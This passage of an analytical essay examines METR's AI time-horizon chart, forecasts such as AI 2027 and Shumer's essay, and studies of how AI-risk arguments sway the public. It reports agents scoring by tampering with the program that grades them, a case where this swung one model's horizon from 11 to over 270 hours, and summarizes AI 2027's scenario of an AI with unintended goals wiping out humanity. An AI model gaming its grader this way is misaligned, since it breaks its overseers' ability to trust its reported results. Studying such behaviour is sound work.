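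The trial and the chart can both be right. Developers who know a project well can often fix a problem in a fraction of the time a newcomer would need, so AI can save them much less time. They also have to write instructions, wait for results and check them. Kwa says that METR would have to measure all of this to convert a time horizon into a speed-up, and that doubling the horizon does not halve the human work. The AI may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

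In February 2026, METR published a follow-up and estimated that AI tools now probably made developers about 20% faster. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a claim about current AI. But most people would expect a much larger speed-up from the chart, because Claude Opus 4.6, also released that month, had a 50% horizon several times that of the models available during the first trial.

### When the models outgrew the tasks

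To find a 50% point, METR needs some tasks that a model usually fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed much longer ones. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the chart might soon be obsolete.

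When a model succeeds on nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% at a length where there are few or no tasks, so a handful of results can change the estimate a lot. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 61 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The copy of the data file that Metavert read in October showed no further updates.

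Cheating makes the problem worse. An agent can sometimes get full marks without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. METR searches for such attempts automatically, and several people then review them and decide on the score. For most models, the way cheating is scored makes only a modest difference to the horizon. But when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. The longest tasks in its suite take about 30 hours, so the higher figure extrapolates to tasks nine times as long as any it had tested.

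The chart therefore could not show whether AI was still on the trend in mid-2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software business, leaves out every model with a time horizon above 16 hours and extends the line from the rest. That avoids bad data, but it also excludes the most capable models, which would be the best test of the trend.

METR published new tests on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) summed up the situation in the title of their account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s article on the results, reports that METR had added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving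 exponentially.

Models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, whose doubts about AI risk do not depend on progress being slow, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

On the same day, Naam compared the chart with records of real work at AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculated that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer. METR had warned for more than a year that real work was harder than its tasks, but the gap was larger than most readers of the chart would have guessed.

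Naam's more important claim is that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend on the chart. In 2025, Kwa had predicted that tasks closer to economic output would be harder for AI by a constant factor, but that AI would improve at them at a similar rate. If Naam is right, that prediction is failing, and METR can no longer answer its critics by pointing to the chart's slope.

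Four months at one company is a short record, however. Researchers may also give harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible tasks, but his adjustments don't account for any shift toward harder work.

### What people concluded from the same line

The *New York Times* article calls the chart a Rorschach test. Optimists about the technology took it to mean that AI would soon be able to do most of what a skilled person can do, while people worried about AI safety took it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Chief executives changed their companies' strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments, and investors checked each update for signs that the boom was ending or speeding up. This is one journalist's account, not a survey, so it doesn't show how many of these people changed their minds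 after seeing the chart.

The argument for investing in AI companies, like the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, depends on premises that METR's data don't test. An investor who expects high returns has to believe that customers will pay for AI that can do longer tasks and that the AI companies will keep the profits.

People who agreed that the trend was important still disagreed about what would come next. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It concludes that human-level general AI might be about three years away. But it expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning.

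The same readers could also use a new data point to argue for caution. When the LessWrong user tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, another user replied that the model's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the steepest curve in AI 2027, on which the horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. Derek Thompson takes a middle position, and expects AI to be more chaotic than skeptics believe but to have less economic impact than most enthusiasts predict.

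METR's own researchers also disagree. The *New York Times* journalist asked them how likely an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, was to begin in 2026. Although they all knew the data and its faults better than almost anyone, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

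## AI 2027, "Something Big Is Happening" and other popular uses of the trend

METR published its chart with long lists of caveats, but many people learned of the trend from popular texts that omitted most of them. *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published the blog post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* in September 2025. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, published "Something Big Is Happening" in February 2026, and *Fortune* printed a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

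| Text | Messenger | Figures | Comparison | What readers should conclude or do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Forecasters at a non-profit | Projected AI abilities, computing power and research speed | The Industrial Revolution | Take superintelligence within a few years seriously |
| *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* | A researcher at an AI company | METR's chart and an OpenAI test of office work | The first weeks of Covid-19 | Expect the trend to continue |
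| "Something Big Is Happening" | The head of an AI start-up | METR's task lengths and his own experience | February 2020 | Use AI every day and build up savings |
| *When AI builds itself* | An AI company | METR's task lengths and internal data | Nuclear arms control | Create a way to slow or pause AI |

Only Favaro and Clark ask for a way to slow AI down. Someone could follow all of Shumer's advice and remain a skeptic of AI risk.

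### A curve that reaches infinity

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues use a story to explain why capable AI would be dangerous, since a capability graph doesn't explain this. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and one of them turns out to have goals nobody intended. In one ending, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and regains control. The story makes the danger easy to picture, but it can't show how likely it is.

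Accounts differ on how much *AI 2027* relied on METR's chart. Naam writes that *AI 2027* based its forecasts on METR's way of measuring task length, and Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, calling METR's benchmark the best available. But METR released the chart only about two weeks before the scenario came out, too late to shape much of the story. The forecast published with the scenario used two methods to predict when superhuman coders would arrive, one of which was extending METR's trend. The chart became more important later, when the organization's next forecasting model originally used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would replace a company's programmers, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

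The best-known criticism of the dates is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The forecast gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon by then.

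titotal objected that on such a curve the starting point hardly matters. A simplified version shows why. The table gives the number of months until AI can do tasks of about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, ignoring any extra speed-up from AI doing research.

| Time horizon today | Doubles every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
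| About 1 minute | 68 months | 33 months |
| About 1 second | 92 months | 36 months |

If today's time horizon were one second instead of an hour, steady doubling would delay the milestone by four years, but the accelerating curve would delay it by only nine months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve and very little on METR's measurements. titotal also argued that AI 2027 gave little reason for choosing this curve, and that it fit METR's older data poorly.

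Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he still thought acceleration was likely. One reason is that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Another is that an AI that could do any task people can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. This second argument seems right if such an AI arrives, but skeptics doubt that it will, and the argument doesn't show when the curve would start to steepen.

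Forecasts from the trend depend heavily on the choice of curve. In the discussion of *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a commenter with their own timelines model grants that if horizons just keep doubling every seven months, it is hard to get to human-level general AI within a few years. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were saying that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". People disagreed strongly about the acceleration, and their different assumptions could lead to vastly different dates. It was also unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough for an AI to replace a company's programmers.

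### Dates that moved in both directions

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 and some of his co-authors expected later dates, but the title tied the project to a single year. His dates then moved later, and by the end of 2025 his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier again, to mid-2028. He changed it partly because new models in METR's data had stayed on the fast trend, which led him to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he lowered the time horizon he thought an AI would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. So even people who study the chart closely can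 move their forecasts a long way by changing a judgment that the chart can't settle.

The next big change came in November, prompted by a study of Anthropic's internal data rather than a new point on the time-horizon chart. METR spent 11 weeks examining the data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. They now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers, which is harder than replacing its programmers, to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

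Good forecasters revise their forecasts, but their revisions should go in both directions, because if they could tell in advance that they would later push a date back, they should push it back now. A date that moves back by a year every year is more suspicious. Frequent large revisions still show that the earlier dates were uncertain, and a skeptic can reasonably ask why the newest one deserves more confidence.

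The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the authors' worries, thought the November revision was a shift in the right direction but warned that some people were taking it too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of AI that could automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also pointed out that in an exponential forecast, a small change in the assumed acceleration can move the date dramatically.

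One example suggests that revised dates can change minds in both directions. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, reports that Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that often covers AI risk, became bearish about AI progress when timelines such as those in *AI 2027* lengthened. He reversed his view after programmers became enthusiastic about Claude Opus 4.5, citing evidence that included METR's chart and Anthropic's revenue. Twyman admits he is no expert on the chart but can see that it is going up. Wiblin already followed AI closely, though, so his case doesn't show how the revisions affected the trust of people who had doubted the scenario from the start. A skeptic who remembers only the title and the postponement may not have noticed that the date later moved earlier again.

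### Telling skeptics that they don't understand exponentials

Schrittwieser worked on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, before joining Anthropic. He wrote his post when many commentators were calling AI a bubble. He compared them to the politicians and journalists who kept treating Covid-19 as a remote possibility after the exponential trend had made the pandemic obvious. In his view, people saw AI make mistakes and wrongly concluded that it would never do the work well.

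He cited METR's chart, which by then showed GPT-5 and other new models at more than two hours, and GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI's work with that of human experts. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, the test covers sectors such as healthcare, finance and manufacturing. Adding GDPval was a sensible response to the complaint that METR measures only software tasks, although a single test of this kind can't establish a long trend.

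Schrittwieser predicted from these trends that AI would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. On METR's 50% measure, Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark months early, reaching about 12 hours in February 2026. On the 80% measure, Claude Mythos Preview reached only about three hours that spring. Schrittwieser also confused how long a task takes a human with how long an AI can work alone. Still, anyone who had expected the trend to stop in September 2025 was much further off.

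His title attributes the disagreement to a failure to understand exponential growth. AISafetyMemes, a social media account quoted in *Jolting hypothesis confirmed* (Orban, 2025), says this more rudely. It recommends showing METR's chart to anyone who suffers from "Exponential Slope Blindness" and adds, "Help is available." The account's followers probably enjoyed the joke, but it seems unlikely to persuade the people it mocks.

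That diagnosis is also wrong for many of them, as it would have been for Paul Allen when he disputed Kurzweil's charts. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, agreed that recent coding tools were a real advance. But he thought much of the progress came from adding conventional software, such as code interpreters, to the models. If so, the chart doesn't show that making language models larger will keep the trend going. He may be wrong about the cause of the progress, but his objection isn't about the arithmetic.

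### Shumer and February 2020

Shumer addressed people who didn't follow AI. He asked them to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed strange. About three weeks later, he wrote, the world had changed. He thought AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid."

This opening is effective because nearly every adult remembers being surprised by the pandemic. The original version, which Matt Mullenweg quotes in *Matt: Something Big*, then reminds readers that they were eating in restaurants and planning trips at the time. Readers can remember how fast that changed without understanding a logarithmic axis.

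The argument has a serious weakness. If disbelief is a phase people go through before a disaster, a reader who finds the essay overblown seems to confirm it. But false alarms also seem overblown at first, and readers can't tell from one warning that came true how often such warnings do. Swine flu, for example, spread around the world in 2009 but turned out much milder than many people had feared.

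Shumer's comparison of AI to a pandemic also makes AI seem dangerous without an argument that it is, although he predicts benefits as well as losses. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) object that referring to a pandemic that killed millions will inevitably frighten people. They note that Shumer later said he had not meant to scare anyone.

Shumer's evidence came mostly from his own work. He said that he could describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours and return to find it finished, usually with nothing to correct. In the full essay, he also cited METR, writing that AI could now complete tasks that take an expert nearly five hours and that this length was doubling about every seven months, or possibly every four. He then projected that AI would be able to work on its own for days within a year, weeks within two years and a month within three.

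That projection is cautious if the trend holds. Starting from five hours, a seven-month doubling time gives 16 hours after one year, 54 after two and about 177 (roughly a month of full-time work) after three. A four-month doubling time gives more than a year of full-time work after three years. But Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, pointed out that Shumer left out the 50% success rate and METR's focus on software tasks. Someone who read that AI can do five-hour tasks would naturally assume it usually succeeds.

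*Fortune*'s version of "Something Big Is Happening" left out the METR figures. It kept the comparison to the pandemic, the description of AI building finished apps, and a lawyer's remark that AI gets better at his work every couple of months. So even if the essay convinced many people, the trend data may have had little to do with it.

Shumer recommended paying $20 a month for a good AI model, practicing with it for an hour a day, saving money and avoiding new debt. According to Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening*, he told CNBC that his "core message" was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI. People who expect AI to be hugely beneficial could take this career advice as readily as people who fear it.

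### Eighty million views

The essay had nearly 50 million views on X when Marcus replied to it, and The Free Press' *Are We at an AI Precipice?* later put the number at more than 80 million. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equates 72 million views with more than a third of the platform's users. But X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen and can count the same person several times, so the total doesn't show how many people saw the essay, let alone how many read all 5,000 words. The technology writer Om Malik says in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) that he needed about a dozen attempts to finish it.

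Even a count of people who finished the post would not show how many changed their minds. Many who shared it already agreed with it. WordPress co-founder Mullenweg said it was the post he had wanted to write himself. Siegler recommended it in *Love It If We Made It* because ordinary readers could understand it and discuss it over dinner. Others shared it to criticize it, which would also have added to its views.

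The replies show how much the critics already accepted. Malik didn't dispute that other professions might follow programming. Chilson and Frazier agreed that AI can do complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed. Marcus granted that something had changed recently and that people could now leave coding tools to do more on their own. In *Fact checking AI claims*, Weeks called the 2020 comparison fundamentally wrong but agreed that AI's abilities were advancing fast. She had been following AI's effects on work for almost two years, so she didn't need Shumer to convince her of that.

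Neither Marcus nor Chilson and Frazier cite a poll or an experiment on how the essay affected readers' beliefs. An experiment would be fairly easy to run, because two versions of the essay already exist. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the full essay, the same essay without METR's figures, or an unrelated article. A few weeks later, they could ask what people expected AI to do, how likely they thought catastrophe was, and whether they had bought a subscription. This would separate the effect of the trend from the effect of Shumer's story, which view counts on X can't do.

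### Why AI doesn't spread like a virus

The most common objection to the pandemic comparison was that AI doesn't reach people the way a virus does. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, observes that Covid-19 spread regardless of human institutions, while AI has to get past regulators, purchasing departments, liability rules and organizations that are slow to change. According to TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026), the hosts of the technology show TBPN argued that AI would affect one sector at a time, whereas Covid-19 threatened everyone at once.

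This is a good objection to Shumer's timing. A hospital has to decide to buy an AI system, check that it is legal and work out who is responsible when it fails, while a virus doesn't need permission to infect anyone. In May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* similarly argued that METR's newest record would not by itself persuade companies to let AI work unsupervised.

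Shumer had partly anticipated this objection. He told readers that regulation, liability and institutional inertia would slow AI down in some industries, but that they would only "buy time". So he and his critics disagree mainly about how long the delay will last. The TBPN hosts also cited a report of more than 130,000 new jobs in a month when forecasters had expected 65,000. That counts against the idea that mass unemployment had already begun, but Shumer was talking about the next one to five years.

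Slow adoption in most of the economy would delay many of the job losses Shumer predicts, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe. Hospitals and law firms may adopt AI slowly, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends, and the scenario in *AI 2027* begins with AI companies automating their research. To answer Kokotajlo, a skeptic needs a different argument, for example that AI research has its own bottlenecks.

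### What the messengers stand to gain

Shumer is chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes the writing assistant HyperWrite. He tells readers near the start that he has spent six years building and investing in AI companies. *Response to Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening'* (2026) accuses him of giving urgent advice that increases AI companies' revenue. Marcus adds that others couldn't reproduce the results Shumer claimed for an earlier AI model.

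But his interests are mixed. He recommends ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers are building features like HyperWrite's into their own products, so his company could be in trouble if his predictions are right. He gains more obviously from the attention, since the essay tells readers to follow him on X for advice about new models.

The critics have interests too. Chilson and Frazier work for the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, and their article promotes state laws that would limit restrictions on using AI. Marcus has been criticizing claims about language models for years. Nearly everyone who argues about AI has some interest in the debate, so having one shouldn't disqualify a person from it.

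A company that warns about its own product invites more suspicion. Anthropic has warned that AI could become able to build its own successors, which might make it harder for people to keep control. Some journalists took this as advertising. In Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether the warning was "more marketing hype and bluster". Readers who suspect this will probably discount the graphs along with the warning.

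The piece reads like a mix of advocacy and careful reporting. Favaro and Clark write that engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one test, AI models suggested the next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone off course. A separate copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. They add in a footnote that at 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

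Favaro and Clark's account of METR's trend is less careful. The main text says that the length of tasks AI can "reliably complete" is doubling every four months, and only a footnote explains that METR's main measure uses a 50% success rate. They also consider whether the trend is an S-curve, but think this is unlikely because no capability they can measure has slowed down. The arithmetic of S-curves shows that this is weak evidence about how far away the ceiling is.

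Anthropic's proposal is also more limited than some reports suggested. The headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) includes the claim that the company "urges a global pause". The proposal, as quoted in Scientific American, is that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Anthropic says it would expect to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A skeptic could object that this promise is easy to make because the means of verification don't exist yet. But a company that only wanted to sell more AI would have little reason to propose creating ways to verify a pause.

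Readers can partly check such claims against data that AI companies publish about themselves. Naam made a first attempt in September 2026, using OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* found that OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes. *AI 2027* had projected that length to be about 11 hours in July 2026, or 44 times longer. Naam acknowledges that the tasks are not directly comparable, but says the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

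This makes the forecasts look worse, but it also makes OpenAI look more honest, because a company that wanted only to exaggerate its progress would not have published those numbers. Naam also credits Anthropic's own figures, which showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of its research tasks but completing none fully autonomously.

Self-interest can also lead a company to play down its progress. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, the company said it had not reached that point. METR then investigated and estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes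 METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already passed its own threshold.

Outsiders can't check that conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most convincing from the public report. Naam calls this irresponsible. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* says deciding how much of the report to believe takes a lot of guesswork. METR is more independent than the companies, and The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR accepts free computing credits from them but no money. But its independence can't fully make up for the missing evidence.

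Some skeptics, however, trust the data but disagree about what it implies. In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research AI now leads. Narayanan thanked the company for its transparency and did not dispute the data, but he didn't think the chart meant that an intelligence explosion was close. He argued that people can delegate a task to AI without automating it, and that automating every task still wouldn't automate the whole process, because people do essential, hard-to-specify work between tasks. Programmers at many companies already had AI write nearly all their code, but the benefits to users were still unclear. He thinks this human bottleneck helps people stay in control, and that regulators should watch especially closely any company that tries to remove it.

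## Tests of AI-risk arguments on the public

Nobody seems to have published a randomized experiment that shows people a real chart of AI progress and then measures how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Researchers have run similar experiments with graphs of temperatures and Covid-19 cases, so this one wouldn't be hard to do. The nearest evidence comes from tests of articles, headlines, short arguments and a public talk about AI risk.

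Most people in these tests had heard of AI but probably hadn't thought much about whether it could cause a catastrophe. Committed skeptics have heard the arguments and rejected them, so a message that worries newcomers may have no effect on skeptics.

### A trend argument given to AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to testing a graph. The 111 participants were AI experts, mostly academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading a short, randomly assigned passage. One passage was from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that extends AI trends a few years into the future. The others were by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, by Bill Joy, and by a *WIRED* journalist whose article didn't mention extinction and served as the comparison. Field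 doesn't say whether the Aschenbrenner excerpt included a chart.

No passage clearly changed the experts' views. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect and doesn't show that trend arguments fail with experts.

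Field asked people to write down what they found most implausible or problematic about their passage. One said that talk of order-of-magnitude improvements every few years reminded them of Kurzweil's books. Another complained that the author had extrapolated "naively from a graph/set of datapoints", and pointed out that extending Moore's law far enough would give transistors smaller than physics allows. Both experts understood exponential growth but didn't believe it would continue.

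The second expert added that they would be rich from the stock market if trends could predict the future. That comparison doesn't work well, because investors who expect a share price to rise buy now, which pushes the price up and removes the trend. Nothing similar stops a predictable trend in AI. The point about physical limits is much better, although it doesn't show that AI is close to such a limit.

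Before the reading, 42% of the experts agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A graph of AI progress is relevant to both questions. Field published the results before METR released its chart, so some of these experts may have changed their minds since. But a graph can't show whether future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, as 37% of the experts believed, or whether people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, as 35% believed.

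### News of progress, and dates

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, tested how people react to news of AI progress without an argument about danger. They gave 1,491 American adults short texts about recent advances in language, medicine and dating. One group read about AI advances, including GPT-4 and a program that detects cervical cancer, while the other read about advances that didn't involve AI.

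People trusted the AI advances less, and the gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating. For the language models, fear explained more of the gap than excitement, understanding or expected benefits to society did. So news of AI progress can make some people uneasy even when nobody argues that AI is dangerous. But each group rated the advances it had read about, so the experiment doesn't show whether the texts lowered anyone's trust in AI. It also measured only trust, and someone can distrust a dating chatbot without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe.

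People who argue from a graph usually also give a date. In Menon and Zhang's experiment on job losses, bringing the date closer generally made no difference to people's concern. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that of the three groups given a date (2026, 2030 or 2060), only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about losing jobs than the control group. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than the earlier dates. If that guess is right, anyone who extends a steep trend to a date two years away may lose some readers by naming the date.

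### An argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans, conducted in four rounds. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

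In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24%. This split is weak evidence of any effect, because if people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. The researchers introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only claimed that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. It ranked third from last at raising their estimates, ahead of two real arguments.

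The control suggests that people's ratings of an argument are a very poor measure of whether it persuaded them. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. An experiment on AI charts would need a similar control, such as a steep graph of something harmless, because people might respond to any rising line that a researcher describes as alarming.

The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who chose from a set of ranges gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because the ranges included "under 1%" and made low answers seem normal. Many participants probably didn't have a definite probability in mind until the poll asked for one. Committed skeptics are more likely to have one and to give the same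 answer twice.

The argument from speed was among the three that raised risk estimates most. AI Impacts describes all three as arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a new kind of agent did less well, and the argument that experts are worried did worst.

This is mildly encouraging for people who argue from graphs, since a graph of AI progress is also about speed. But the poll presented speed as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, which a graph alone does not do. Only about 45 people read each argument in the main round, so a second poll could easily rank the arguments differently.

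The clearest result came from a version that showed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people who saw this version, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimate than lowered it. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, but a split of 21 to 7 would be unusual by chance.

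Outside experiments, people often see both sides of an argument. Readers who find METR's chart in Marcus's newsletter also see his objections to it, and committed skeptics can think of the objections themselves. So experiments that present only one side probably overstate how persuasive an argument would be to the public, especially to skeptics.

### Why researchers should not just ask people whether they changed their minds

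Wilson's pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, reports a much more impressive result. 100 Americans spent about three minutes on a survey that included one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 2% said less concerned. Wilson concludes that public concern about AI is quite easy to influence.

AI Impacts found that only 20% of people raised their estimates after reading an argument. The way Wilson asked the question probably explains much of the difference, though Wilson's texts may also have been better. Wilson didn't measure participants' concern before the reading, so they had to remember how worried they used to be. That is hard, and someone who has just read something alarming may assume they were calmer before. Participants could also guess what Wilson hoped to hear. The answer options made this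 worse, because three were degrees of greater concern and only one was for less concern. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

When a study asks the same question before and after the reading, people don't have to remember what they used to think, but the method has other problems. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a study, published by April 2023, in which 500 American and Dutch adults read an article or watched a video about the dangers of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Some people may have raised their answer because they could tell what the study was for, and the study can't show how many because everyone in it saw a warning about AI.

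Researchers can separate these effects with a control group. Suppose people who read about gardening raise their estimates by 4 points when asked a second time, and people who read about AI raise theirs by 7. The article about AI then accounts for only 3 of the 7 points. Wilson assigned the four texts at random, but all four were about AI risk, so comparing them can show only which worked best. The differences in their effects weren't statistically significant.

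The way researchers count can also hide people who lowered their estimate of the risk. When Existential Risk Observatory reported how many people its articles and videos had influenced, it counted anyone whose estimate fell as "no effect", along with those whose estimate hadn't changed. This method would have hidden that almost as many people in the AI Impacts poll lowered their estimate as raised it.

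### Headlines and campaign messages

The best evidence that messages about AI catastrophe can change beliefs comes from three large experiments with control groups. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Some read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing quality similar across topics.

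People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did. In two of the experiments, the difference was 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale, roughly what would result if one person in four had raised their rating by a point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the scale. That difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

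The question behind these ratings was ambiguous, because it asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A skeptic who thinks AI could in principle wipe out humanity, but almost certainly won't, has no clear way to answer. The headlines may have convinced some people only that a catastrophe is possible, which is a much smaller change than convincing them it is likely.

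Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test whether talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already does, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. People who read about extinction remained worried about bias, misinformation and job losses, and rated these as more likely than an existential catastrophe. This weakens one popular reason for dismissing warnings about AI risk, at least as a claim about public opinion. Governments and research funders might still be distracted, but an experiment with headlines can't test that.

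A message that raises concern can still be a poor choice for a campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages about AI that would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling.

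Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about mental health and inequality did poorly, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers, who say they belong to the AI safety community, advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead.

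But this kind of test can't show that messages about extinction fail. Respondents had to pick the least compelling of every four messages, so some theme would have come last even if all six had worried people. Respondents also weren't asked for their opinions about AI before and after reading the messages. The results of the headline experiments and the message test can therefore both be right, since reading about extinction could make someone slightly more worried about it while they still care more about their job.

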